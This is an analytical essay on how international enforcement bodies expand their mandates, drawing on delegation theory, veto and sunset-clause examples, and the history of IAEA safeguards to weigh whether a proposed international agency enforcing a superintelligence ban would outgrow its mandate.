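# Mandate expansion in international enforcement bodies and what it predicts for an AI ban agency

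## The claim that an AI ban agency would outgrow its mandate

An international organization's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states have formally given it. Mandate expansion is any growth in the organization's subject matter, powers, targets or duration, whoever starts it. For example, a body that began by inspecting one industry may later inspect three, gain the right to impose fines, or continue after the emergency that led states to create it has ended. Mission creep is mandate expansion that happens gradually and without a clear decision by the member states to authorize it.

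Some campaigners and legislators want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people and beyond their control. An AI ban agency is the international body that would verify and enforce that ban, probably by monitoring the specialised chips and data centres needed to train the most advanced models. No such agency exists, and states have not agreed to create one. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to begin discussions on a shared framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the Barbados summit where he spoke did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Four days earlier Donald Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist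 regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*.

The nearest thing to a new intergovernmental body is the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding treaty (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Nine more have signed since. Its tasks are technology exchange and joint projects, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, and do not include prohibition.

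### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson argued that strong AI regulation would spread in an essay from about early September 2026, to which he added a note on 9 September. He starts by observing that many agencies have slowly widened their scope even while public opinion and the relevant technology stayed the same. He names none of these agencies, and the regulators his readers know best are national ones, overseen by a legislature and courts. International bodies, which answer to sovereign states, may behave differently, so this premise needs support from outside the essay.

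His next premise, which is specific to AI, is that no clear line divides AI from other software. Today's most advanced systems have a recognizable structure, and rules could apply to that structure alone, but engineers might build powerful systems in many other ways. A broader definition, such as a system that helps people do things, would cover most software. Hanson therefore sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up in charge of most of the world's software and hardware.

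Supporters of a ban reply that they want to forbid something much narrower. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, exempts "AI in general" and confines the prohibition to swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, draws the line by date instead, saying that companies could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and the public could keep using today's chatbots. Both lines are clear enough as statements of purpose, but inspectors can't measure either one, since they can't visit a data centre and read off a system's capacity to outcompete humanity. They would need a stand-in such as a FLOP threshold, which limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Once a developer built something dangerous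 below that limit, the agency would have a good reason to ask for a lower one.

Some designs avoid mandate expansion by giving the agency a broad mandate from the start. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of earlier proposals to pause AI, includes David Manheim's suggestion of a monitoring agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would approve small systems quickly and examine new frontier models closely, so it would handle a lot of ordinary software from its first day. That breadth would not be mandate expansion if the founding states had chosen it, though critics might still dislike it.

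The premise about cost is the most important, because it implies that the agency would expand even if its officials wanted only to do their original job. Hanson estimates that the cost of having an AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. At threefold it would cost $37 million, and at thirtyfold about $37,000. To keep the same capability out of everyone's reach, the agency would have to watch more states and firms every year, and in time more kinds of hardware.

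One way out that Hanson considers is to regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time and relax the rules on older levels of capability. He grants that this might make sense if the strongest AIs could keep weaker ones in check. But if the rules stop the frontier from advancing, the agency would still expand, because more actors could afford to reach that frontier each year.

The estimate is limited because it measures the price of using AI during four years of heavy investment and largely unrestricted research, and a ban would remove some of what drove that price down. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), opposes a pause. It argues that AI progress depends on investment and Moore's law (the long-run tendency of computing power per chip to double about every two years), and that a pause would scare investors away. If only Moore's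 law remained and costs fell in step with it, the $1 billion task would still cost about $350 million after three years, and the agency's list of targets would grow slowly. But researchers could still find more efficient methods on cheap machines. To stop them, the agency would have to police research as well as chips, which would expand its subject matter if its founders had given it only chips to watch.

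Hanson's remaining premise is that a "pause" could last very long. He thinks the word misleads, because people have little reason to expect a breakthrough soon in controlling AI, and the regulation would last for as long as regulators express concern. In a note added on 9 September, he argues that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so a ban on powerful AI would hold back the learning that might justify lifting it. Advocates of a ban also see little prospect of a breakthrough soon. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* bases its case on the absence of any technical solution in sight.

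How long a ban lasts depends a good deal on who may declare its purpose fulfilled. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt endorses a coalition's demand for a halt until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and there is strong public support. People outside the agency would make that judgement, though somebody would still have to certify that scientists agreed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would pause advanced AI until guidelines are in force, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Officials could end that pause by writing the guidelines, or prolong it by failing to write them.

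A temporary halt can also become permanent without any bureaucratic delay. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the German government shut down the country's oldest reactors for three months, and that summer parliament voted to close every reactor in the country. This lengthened the halt, but it was not mandate creep, because a legislature decided it openly.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long halt to AI is low. She argues that if the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will not forget about it, and that people today have no good reason to think themselves more capable of acting than their successors. wolajacy expects the opposite, arguing that lost investment would be hard to win back. That argument is about markets and could be correct even if the enforcing agency never gained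 new powers, so it does not support the claim that agencies outgrow their mandates.

The main evidence against this claim comes from Hanson himself, who notes that global regulators have so far mostly had weak powers. They can reprimand and encourage, but they cannot force a nation to comply. He concludes that AI regulation would have to be a large exception, and that a regime covering many nations would in effect require a world government. An AI ban agency that resembled existing bodies would probably be too weak to oppress anyone, and perhaps too weak to enforce the ban. For the ban to work, states would have to give the agency unusual powers, and the mild record of existing bodies would then be a poor guide to how it would behave. Hanson also allows that a bad enough problem can justify a remedy despite the danger of expansion, so the choice depends on how likely and how harmful an escape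 of powerful AI would be.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The fear that a ban would end in tyranny combines three claims. The first is that the agency's remit would grow to cover more subjects and actors, and for longer. The second is that coercive power would grow with the remit, so that the agency, or states acting in its name, could search, punish or use force over more matters. The third is that the result would be oppressive and irreversible. The extreme form is stable totalitarianism, total political control that lasts indefinitely because nothing inside or outside it can end it. Past dictatorships have fallen to revolts, succession struggles and foreign armies. A worldwide dictatorship would face no foreign armies, which is one reason critics worry more about global enforcement than about national regulators.

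Hanson warns of a regulator that oversees most of computing and is backed by something like a world government, but he does not predict that it would be a tyranny or that nobody could ever remove it.

Each of the three developments can happen without the others. An organization may add a dozen topics to its annual reports without gaining power over anyone. It may win the right to make surprise visits to factories it already inspects, which expands its coercive power but not its remit. A body that coordinates international post could last for centuries without oppressing anyone. Coercion can also grow outside the agency. Global News reported that violators would face up to 20 years in prison under the Sanders and Casar bill, and national courts would impose those sentences. An international agency with no police of its own could therefore be central to a harsh system if its member states wrote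 harsh laws to implement its rules.

Each claim depends on the one before, so proving the first leaves most of the argument unproven. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a growing remit is 80 percent, the chance of growing coercion given a growing remit is 30 percent, and the chance of lasting oppression given both is 10 percent. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.4 percent. A critic can fairly answer that 2.4 percent is high for a permanent disaster. But the number depends as much on the two later estimates as on the first, and histories of agencies that took on new subjects are direct evidence only for the first. No international organization has ever become a totalitarian government, so the evidence on lasting oppression has to be indirect. The closest substitute is the record of whether states managed to refuse, escape or undo expansions they disliked.

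### Four questions for each expansion

Since "the agency grew" can describe very different events, it helps to put the same four questions to each expansion.

What grew? The answer may be subject matter, powers, targets or duration, and only growth in powers bears directly on coercion.

The push to expand a mandate may come from the secretariat (the organization's permanent staff), from powerful states, or from an outside shock such as the discovery of a secret weapons programme. The remedy depends on the source. Tighter supervision by member states may restrain an ambitious staff, but it will do little when the strongest members want the expansion.

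A formal vote or a new treaty shows that states consented to an expansion, at least those that voted for it. Silence is harder to interpret, because states that read about a new activity and don't object may approve of it or may not care enough to fight it. Under the definition of mission creep, their silence does not authorize the activity.

Did states later reverse the expansion? They can end a power by vote, cut its funding, or let it lapse under a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it.

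A hypothetical case illustrates the questions. Twelve coastal states set up a ten-year inspectorate to check tuna boats for a banned kind of net. In the third year, the staff begin to report on crews' working conditions as well, without formal approval, and in the sixth year the states object and stop it. In the fifth year, reporters find smuggled weapons on a tuna boat, and the two largest importers of tuna win a majority vote to let inspectors board without notice. In the tenth year, all twelve states vote to drop the end date at the request of the same two importers.

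| Expansion | What grew | Who started it | Did states consent? | Was it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on crews | Subject matter | Secretariat | No clear decision | Yes, after three years |
| Boarding without notice | Powers | Powerful states, after a shock | Yes, by majority | No |
| Removal of the end date | Duration | Powerful states | Yes, unanimously | No |

All three changes are mandate expansion, but only the reports on crews are mission creep, and they were also the easiest change to undo. The one increase in coercive power came from two importing states with majority support, and closer supervision of the staff would not have prevented it.

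## What theories of delegation and bureaucracy predict

Political scientists have two main explanations of why international organizations do things their founders never planned. Principal-agent theory, which began in economics, focuses on the bargain between the states that hand over authority (the principals) and the organization that uses it (the agent). A sociological account focuses instead on the organization's staff and how experts come to see new problems as part of their job. The two explanations give different causes for mandate expansion, so they imply different precautions for an AI ban agency.

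### Why states delegate, and what it costs them

Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act on a principal's behalf. The grant must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. AI companies, scientists and campaigners might influence an AI ban agency by lobbying its staff or the governments behind it, but under this definition they would not be its principals, because they could not grant or revoke its authority.

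States delegate to an international organization when they expect to gain more than they lose. The organization can check whether other governments keep their promises, collect expertise in one place and settle disputes. Sometimes states create one because they are unable or unwilling to do the work themselves, as Barnett and Finnemore observe in *Rules for the World* (2004). Rival governments that agreed to ban advanced AI would have a further reason to delegate, since each would probably object to the other's officials inspecting its data centres.

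The losses from delegation include anything the agent does against the principals' wishes and the time and money the principals spend writing its instructions and supervising it, so delegating to even a perfectly loyal staff involves some loss. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation when states want different things, or when an organization's voting rules don't match the real distribution of power. By this reasoning, an AI ban agency would be hard to found if small countries could outvote the countries that make the chips.

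Agency slack is action by an agent that its principals did not want, and it takes two forms. An agent shirks when it puts in as little effort as it can, for example by ignoring violations to avoid a quarrel with a large member. It slips when it moves policy towards its own preferences, such as by starting to inspect an industry against its members' wishes. Critics of an AI ban mostly fear slippage, but the ban's supporters have at least as much reason to fear shirking.

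Staff can get away with slack partly because they know things that governments don't. Inspectors see the data centre, while most diplomats see only the report. It is unclear how large this advantage is. Barnett and Finnemore argued in 1999 that organizations gain an information advantage over their members by making states transparent to one another, but wrote in their 2004 book that organizations seldom hold facts that interested powerful states lack. Both could be true of an AI ban agency, because a government with intelligence services and a large chip industry could check much of what the inspectors told it, while a small member could check very little.

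Disagreement among the principals also helps staff escape control, because staff can side with whichever members like what they are doing. But Cortell and Peterson point out in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* that members of nearly every organization disagree about something, so disagreement alone can't explain why some staffs escape control and others don't. They therefore look at the voting rules and at whether staff need permission before acting.

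### How states control agents

Cortell and Peterson list four ways states can control an agent, which they take from Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, scholars of American politics. States can write a detailed contract that fixes the agent's tasks, tools and procedures. They can choose staff for their competence and political outlook, and they usually choose the chief executive. They can demand reports and monitor the work. They can set up another agent with opposing interests, so each checks the other.

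In practice, states exert much of their control over international agencies through budgets and vetoes. During the 1960s, developing countries gained a two-thirds majority in the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), and the budget rose steeply on the director-general's recommendation, over the main donors' objections. In 1967 the director-general agreed with key states to cap the budget's annual growth, because he might otherwise have lost the support of the donors, who could stop paying even though they could not win the vote. The largest funders of an AI ban agency would likewise have more control than their share of the votes suggests.

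States can combine wide powers with close control. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, which principals grant on purpose when they set a goal and leave the means open, from autonomy, which is the room for independent action that remains after all controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. The example suggests that states can keep powerful inspectors under control, but also that powerful governments could use that control for their own ends.

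Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that states can control international agents about as well as legislatures can control domestic ones, though the degree varies from case to case. If they are right, the national regulators that Hanson's readers probably have in mind are better evidence about a global agency than they first appear. That supports his comparison but doesn't settle whether states would control such an agency well, since legislatures have controlled some regulators well and others badly.

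### How experts redefine their task

Principal-agent theory needs an assumption about what staff want, because there is no conflict to explain if they want the same thing as states. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), argue that such an assumption is difficult to make for international bodies. A lawyer has her own career and interests before a client hires her, but states create an international organization and write its mission, so it isn't obvious why its staff would want anything else.

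William Niskanen's work on American government agencies suggested that bureaucrats want bigger budgets and more territory. Barnett and Finnemore accept that organizations care about both, but doubt that these aims dominate. They point to many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe who opposed the expansion of their own organizations in the 1990s.

Their alternative draws on the sociologist Max Weber. A bureaucracy has authority because it follows impersonal rules and has specialised knowledge, and both make its decisions look like technical service even when those decisions have large political effects. The staff use this authority to sort the world into categories and settle what contested words mean. For example, the UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee strongly influences who receives protection. A wider definition brings more people under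 the agency's care, even though no state has voted to give it a new power.

International officials can also justify more intervention by broadening the meaning of a term. When "security" meant safety from foreign armies, it gave them little reason to examine a country's internal affairs. After the Cold War, officials from several organizations argued that security also covers threats to individuals, including economic and environmental ones. Under this definition, human rights abuses and disputes over water became possible grounds for international involvement.

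Barnett and Finnemore describe a similar sequence in police training. International organizations trained police in non-Western states because they expected professional policing to help democracy. But professional police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the training grew into a package of legal reforms. Each step made sense given the one before it, so the work could expand without anyone seeking a larger organization.

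This mechanism would be hard to avoid in an AI ban agency, whose staff would have to turn a word like "superintelligence" into categories that inspectors could use. An official who decided that a class of small models counted as a precursor to superintelligence would widen the agency's reach without asking for new powers. Barnett and Finnemore argue in their 2004 book that most large organizations face this problem, because staff must interpret ambiguous founding texts before they can act.

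The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is one of the book's main cases. States explicitly barred the Fund from intervening in domestic economies, but its economists' expertise later made such intervention seem logical and even necessary to those states. A former senior IMF official told Liu (2026), for *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, that the mandate had stayed the same but the list of things the Fund considered "macro-critical", meaning important to the economy as a whole, had changed. According to an Australian Treasury paper that Liu quotes, almost every part of an economy could qualify.

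The IMF case shows that the definition of mission creep can be hard to apply. If staff persuade member states that a new activity is necessary, and the states then clearly approve it, the states have authorized the expansion even though they would not have thought of it themselves. Barnett and Finnemore care mainly about where the idea came from, so they count some expansions as mission creep that the narrower definition would exclude.

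A staff's professional culture can also restrain an organization. Barnett and Finnemore argue that UN peacekeeping officials came to prize impartiality so highly that ignoring crimes against humanity in Rwanda seemed legitimate to them. At the WHO, Director-General Halfdan Mahler warned developing countries in 1983 that political disputes outside the organization's competence could destroy it. Most of his staff were doctors and public health specialists, who tended to see their job as medicine. What an AI ban agency's staff would push for might therefore depend on whom the agency hired. Auditors might be content to count chips, while researchers who believed that any capable AI could end civilization would see many more things to inspect.

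One objection is that the new meanings usually suit powerful states, so what looks like the staff's influence is really that of those states. Barnett and Finnemore reply that this is possible in any given case but needs testing, and that it can't be tested with theories that rule out independent staff from the start. Another weakness, which they partly concede, is that their approach does not yield laws like "if X happens, then Y must follow". It is more useful for understanding expansion afterwards than for predicting when it will occur.

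Cortell and Peterson try to fix this by using culture to explain what staff want and rules to explain whether they get it. WHO staff had the most freedom over expert reports, which the WHO can't force anyone to follow. These reports need only the director-general's approval before publication, and no coalition of states can overturn them. When staff wanted formal rules in a new area, they needed states' votes. A code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes passed in 1981 over the Reagan administration's opposition because enough other states supported it.

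### When officials help to design the organization

Officials from existing international bodies can influence a new organization's mandate before the organization exists. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, examined a random sample of organizations and found that such officials had helped design about 65 percent of them. The figure includes modest help, such as running meetings, as well as drafting whole plans, so it doesn't measure how much the help mattered. Organizations that states founded without this help tended to be political forums, which need little technical expertise.

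Johnson and Urpelainen argue that disagreement between states and officials can lead states to give officials more freedom, contrary to the usual expectation. This can happen when states want a large change, officials want a smaller change in the same direction, and the officials have knowledge the states need. The officials may see little benefit in working hard on a design they dislike, especially if the new body would take over their own programmes. States can then motivate them by letting them shape the design.

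The main example is UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS. By 1993, wealthy donors were tired of paying for separate AIDS programmes at six international organizations and demanded a single body. The organizations' officials opposed the idea, and donors threatened to cut off their funding. The threat was weak because each organization had expertise and local contacts that the new body would need. The donors eventually let the officials design the new body. When UNAIDS began work in 1996, the six organizations, the agents in this case, had permanent seats on the board that would supervise it.

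The result differs for officials who want to go further than the states do. These officials are eager to replace the existing arrangements anyway, so states can limit their freedom without losing their effort. In the Caribbean, the United States used its control over funding to restrain officials of the UN Environment Programme, whose activism in other seas had alarmed it. Most critics of an AI ban have this kind of official in mind, a zealot who wants more control than governments do. Johnson and Urpelainen's argument suggests that governments would anticipate such officials and write a tighter charter.

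There are two reasons for caution in applying this argument to AI. It rests on a formal model, three case studies and simple comparisons within the sample, and only the UNAIDS case directly tests the surprising prediction. It also assumes that officials of existing organizations hold the scarce knowledge. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) know how to run inspections, but private companies hold much of the knowledge about training advanced AI. Governments that needed the companies' help might have to offer them influence over the agency's design in return, and the companies could want a weak agency or one that mainly restrained their competitors.

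### Two states and a veto

A small example shows how much can depend on a single rule. In it, an agency's scope is measured from 0 (it does nothing) to 10 (it oversees all computing), and is currently 3. Two states control the agency jointly. The cautious state wants a scope of 2, the ambitious state wants 6, and the agency's staff want 9. Everyone prefers scopes closer to the one they want.

Suppose first that the agency's decisions stand until both states agree on a replacement. The staff announce a scope of 6. The cautious state wants to cut it, but the ambitious state wants exactly 6 and refuses, so the scope stays at 6.

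The staff can't keep the scope at 9, because both states would prefer a cut. The ambitious state prefers 6, so it would accept anything between 3 and 9 as an improvement, and a cautious state that bargained hard could bring the scope down to just above 3. The staff therefore do best to stop at 6, the highest scope that at least one state will defend.

If the rule were changed so that the agency's decision lapsed unless both states approved it, the ambitious state would approve 6, but the cautious state would refuse because 3 is closer to its preferred scope of 2. The scope would then return to 3. The states and the staff still want the same things, so the three-point difference comes entirely from what happens when the states fail to agree.

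Cortell and Peterson argue more generally that staff can most easily make lasting changes when they may act without prior approval and many members must agree to stop them. If many members must approve an action beforehand, staff can do little on their own. A veto over corrections therefore protects an international body's past decisions, although governments often regard a veto as protection against the body. The arrangement most favourable to expansion would let an AI ban agency's technical staff lower a FLOP threshold on their own and require consensus to reverse the change.

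#### How a ratchet forms

A ratchet, in which powers are easier to add than to remove, can form even when the staff need approval for everything. Suppose the scope is again 3 and any change requires both states' consent. Investigators then discover a secret training project, which frightens the cautious state into wanting a scope of 5. The ambitious state still wants 6. Both prefer 5 to 3, so they approve the increase.

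Two years later the alarm has passed, and the cautious state wants a scope of 2 again. It proposes a return to 3. The ambitious state prefers 5, so it blocks the proposal with the same veto that once let the cautious state block expansion. The scope stays at 5, and the veto rule would keep it there even if the staff were happy to give up the new powers.

A sunset clause changes the result because it changes what happens when the states disagree. If they had approved the wider scope for only two years, the scope would then return to 3 unless both states agreed to renew, and the cautious state would decline. The clause would protect that state only if renewal needed its consent, because the ratchet would return if the staff or the ambitious state could renew alone.

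The results change if a third state wants a scope of 4 and decisions require only a majority, so that any two of the three states can decide. Staff who announced a scope of 6 could no longer keep it, because the states that want 2 and 4 would vote together to lower it. Staff could still gain by putting a proposal to a yes-or-no vote. Starting from a scope of 3, they could propose 4.9, which the middle state would narrowly prefer to 3 and the ambitious state would also support. The ratchet is also weaker, because if the middle state later came to want 2, it could join the cautious state and reverse the expansion.

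The example leaves out that real states can withhold funding, leave an organization, or refuse to cooperate with its inspectors. In 1989 the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, a quarter of the WHO's budget, if the organization admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the director-general arranged a compromise. These options weaken a ratchet more for rich and powerful members than for poor ones, so the same expansion might be reversible for one country and practically permanent for another.

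### Predictions that the cases can test

Liu turns the disagreement between the two traditions into testable predictions. If states control their organizations, a mandate should grow only after states ask for it, whereas if staff are independent, its growth should follow their professional norms and technical judgement. Liu combines the two views, proposing that staff start the expansion themselves but only into matters that their most important member state cares about.

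The staff depend on the leading state's money and attention for their jobs and their chance to do meaningful work. Senior officials can respond to that state's interests without a new mandate by hiring different specialists and giving existing staff different tasks. Liu expects the organization to contract again when the leading state loses interest, whereas a ratchet would prevent that contraction.

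Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, reach a related result with a formal model based loosely on the World Bank. In the model, the secretariat wants as many projects as possible and doesn't care which ones, but it dislikes losing a formal vote, so it adjusts its recommendations towards what the most powerful member wants, even if that member hasn't asked for anything. The model predicts that secretariats will avoid proposals their members would vote down. In the two-state example, staff who needed approval and feared defeat would not ask for a scope of 9.

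This prediction makes the historical record harder to interpret. If members have never rejected a secretariat's proposals, they may be approving whatever the staff want, or the staff may be dropping ambitious ideas before a vote. Abandoned drafts, interviews with officials and private warnings from governments can help distinguish the two. Open complaints also help, because they show where staff misjudged what states would tolerate. In 2023 a senior US Treasury official said that the IMF should not be an expert on climate, although his government supported international climate action.

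The accounts lead to different expectations about each expansion:

| Account | Who starts it? | When? | What stops it? | Does a larger staff matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control | Member states | After a vote or instruction, often following a shock | States refuse or withdraw consent | Little; staff grow after states add tasks |
| Agency slack | Secretariat | When members disagree and staff can act first | Prior approval, budget limits, sunset clauses | Only if rules leave the staff room to act |
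| Professional culture | Secretariat | When experts see a new problem as part of their task | Norms about the proper limits of the job | Less than the staff's profession |
| Anticipation of the leading state | Secretariat | When that state's priorities change | That state's indifference or objections | Little; hiring follows the state's priorities |

The expectations about staff size are inferences from each account's logic. Niskanen's view implies the most direct link between staff size and mandate expansion, since a larger staff would be both a goal of expansion and a means of expanding further. If he is right, big secretariats should expand their mandates more than small ones, even when their rules and leading members are similar. The other accounts could still be right if that prediction failed.

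Money can also come from outside the membership. The political scientist Julia Gray argues that many international economic organizations have widened their scope to attract external financing. An outside funder is not a principal, because it cannot revoke the organization's authority, but it can still reward expansion. Member states that relied on tight budgets to restrain an AI ban agency would also need to control the donations it receives.

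The order of events is often the best evidence of who started an expansion. If staff were doing the new work before states voted for it, state control poorly explains how the work began, even if it needed the vote to continue. If the work began only after a government gave instructions, staff ambition explains little. Reversals are a separate test of the ratchet, which should be strongest where removing a power requires consensus and weakest where the power expires unless members renew it.

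## IAEA safeguards: from declared material to whole states

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks the IAEA uses to try to confirm that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the 1970s, its inspectors mostly counted material that states had reported. Today the agency tries to assess all of a state's nuclear activities. This history is a good test of the competing theories of expansion because, for most steps, the dates of decisions show whether states or staff acted first.

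Member states govern the agency through a 35-nation Board of Governors, which makes most safeguards decisions, and an annual General Conference open to every member. A secretariat under a director-general carries out the inspections.

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe its first safeguards as a system for particular items. The earliest procedures, from 1959, covered a single Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium supplied through the agency. A country could legally keep any amount of other nuclear material without inspection.

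### Comprehensive agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, changed this for every member without nuclear weapons. These states promised never to make such weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Nearly 50 countries worked out the details in 82 meetings, and the IAEA published the resulting model text as INFCIRC/153 in June 1972. Each state is bound by its own treaty with the agency, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the model closely.

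States chose this large expansion openly, and they narrowed the agency's purpose in one respect. Earlier safeguards were meant to prevent any military use of the items they covered, but the NPT forbids only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. A state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA, though no state had done so by 2020. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers did not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. They volunteer facilities for inspection and can withdraw them when they like.

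Under a comprehensive agreement, a state must tell the agency how much nuclear material it has, where the material is kept and how each facility is designed. Inspectors may make ad hoc visits to check the state's first report, and routine visits to agreed points in each facility. They may also ask for a special inspection if they don't have enough information to do their job. During a special inspection, they can visit places the state never declared, but only after consulting the state.

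Most of the routine work is accounting. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should end the year with 110. If inspectors measure 109.2, the plant has 0.8 kilograms of "material unaccounted for", and they have to decide whether measurement errors could explain the gap. Inspectors can use this method to detect the removal of uranium from a plant the agency knows about, but not to find a secret plant that uses its own secret uranium, because neither the plant nor its uranium enters the calculation.

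The agency knew about this weakness. According to Carlson and colleagues, it expected any government building bombs to have hidden facilities, and it designed its checks to notice material moving between hidden and declared facilities. It also recognized that a hidden programme might have no links to declared sites. Inspectors had no way to find such a programme, and people at the time thought nobody would accept "a kind of international police organization" whose inspectors roamed sovereign states. The agency expected governments to report suspicious activity they discovered through their own intelligence.

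### Iraq and the decisions of 1991 to 1993

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a secret weapons programme there. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, describes how the discovery changed what the agency was asked to verify. Until then, the usual view was that it could legally verify only what a state declared. Over the next two years, member states asked it to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if the listed material is there and still in peaceful use, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

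In September 1991, just after South Africa accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Board and the General Conference asked the director-general to verify the correctness and completeness of its inventory. This was the first such request, and it meant inspectors had to look for material missing from South Africa's first report. The agreement was the standard one, so member states had expanded the inspectors' task without giving them new powers.

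In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure, through special inspections, that all material in peaceful use was under safeguards. It did so without a vote, in a chairman's summary of the sense of the meeting. INFCIRC/153 already provided for special inspections, but inspectors could now request one with the Board's open support.

In the Romanian case of June 1992, the government that replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's told the agency that his regime had broken its safeguards agreement, and the Board asked the director-general to inform the Security Council. The case gave inspectors no new access, but it showed that the Board was willing to treat an old violation as non-compliance even though inspectors had not found it.

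North Korea put the agency's authority under the most strain. In February 1993 Director-General Hans Blix told the Board about an anomaly that raised doubts about whether the country had reported all its nuclear material. The Board adopted a resolution calling access to further information and locations "essential and urgent". With the Board's formal backing, inspectors could now demand entry to particular places based on their own analysis. But North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

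### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

At the end of 1993, at the Board's request, the secretariat began developing a full set of measures to strengthen safeguards. It called the work Programme 93+2 because it hoped to finish in two years, and it presented the results in 1995.

The secretariat separated the measures it thought existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority. The most important change in the first group was that analysts would study all the information about a country together, instead of judging each facility separately as they had before. They could then notice, for example, that a country was importing equipment that none of its declared plants could use.

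The secretariat asked for new authority, although it could have claimed that its duty to check whether states' declarations were complete implied a right to go anywhere the check required. This is evidence against the view that international staff take every power they can.

Member states turned the request into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state signs it as a separate agreement alongside its comprehensive one, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as a grant of "further inspection authority". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research and waste, and on its trade in listed equipment. Inspectors can also ask to visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes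 parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

Rockwood explains that comprehensive agreements gave inspectors only limited tools, such as special inspections, for checking whether a state's declarations were complete, while the Protocol makes wider access routine and predictable. The agency could not impose these new powers on a state that declined to sign.

### Integrated safeguards and the state-level concept

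The extra information also let the agency relax some routine checks in countries that it concluded had declared everything. For instance, inspectors might visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times if they were satisfied that the country had no hidden plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The Board took note of this system, called integrated safeguards, in 2002, and the secretariat put it into practice. The system gave the secretariat more say over how much inspection each country received, without giving inspectors any new access.

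In its report on safeguards during 2004, the secretariat used the term "state-level concept" for evaluating a country as a whole and fitting inspections to it. It said it would eventually extend the concept to every country with a comprehensive agreement, including those where it had not yet concluded that the declarations were complete, and it repeated this aim in a 2010 strategic plan. Inspectors had more to verify each year while the safeguards budget stayed flat, so the secretariat wanted to concentrate on the places that mattered most.

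### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

Russia was the first government to seriously challenge the concept, in 2012, and other states took up some of its concerns. They feared that the secretariat would make political and subjective judgments about countries. They also asked what counted as relevant information and whether the secretariat could apply the concept without approval from the Board or the General Conference. Some states even argued that the agency could check completeness only in countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. This account comes from Rockwood, who had been responsible for the legal side of safeguards and disagreed with the critics, so Russia might have put its own case more strongly.

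Rockwood replied that INFCIRC/153 had included the authority to check whether states' declarations were complete from the start, and that member states themselves had asked the secretariat to use it.

Her best evidence on the first point is paragraph 2, which gives the agency "the right and the obligation to ensure" that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. During the 1970–71 negotiations, one country proposed limiting inspections to the material a state had reported, and the drafters explicitly rejected this. The agency also could not ensure that safeguards covered all of that material if it had to accept the state's own list.

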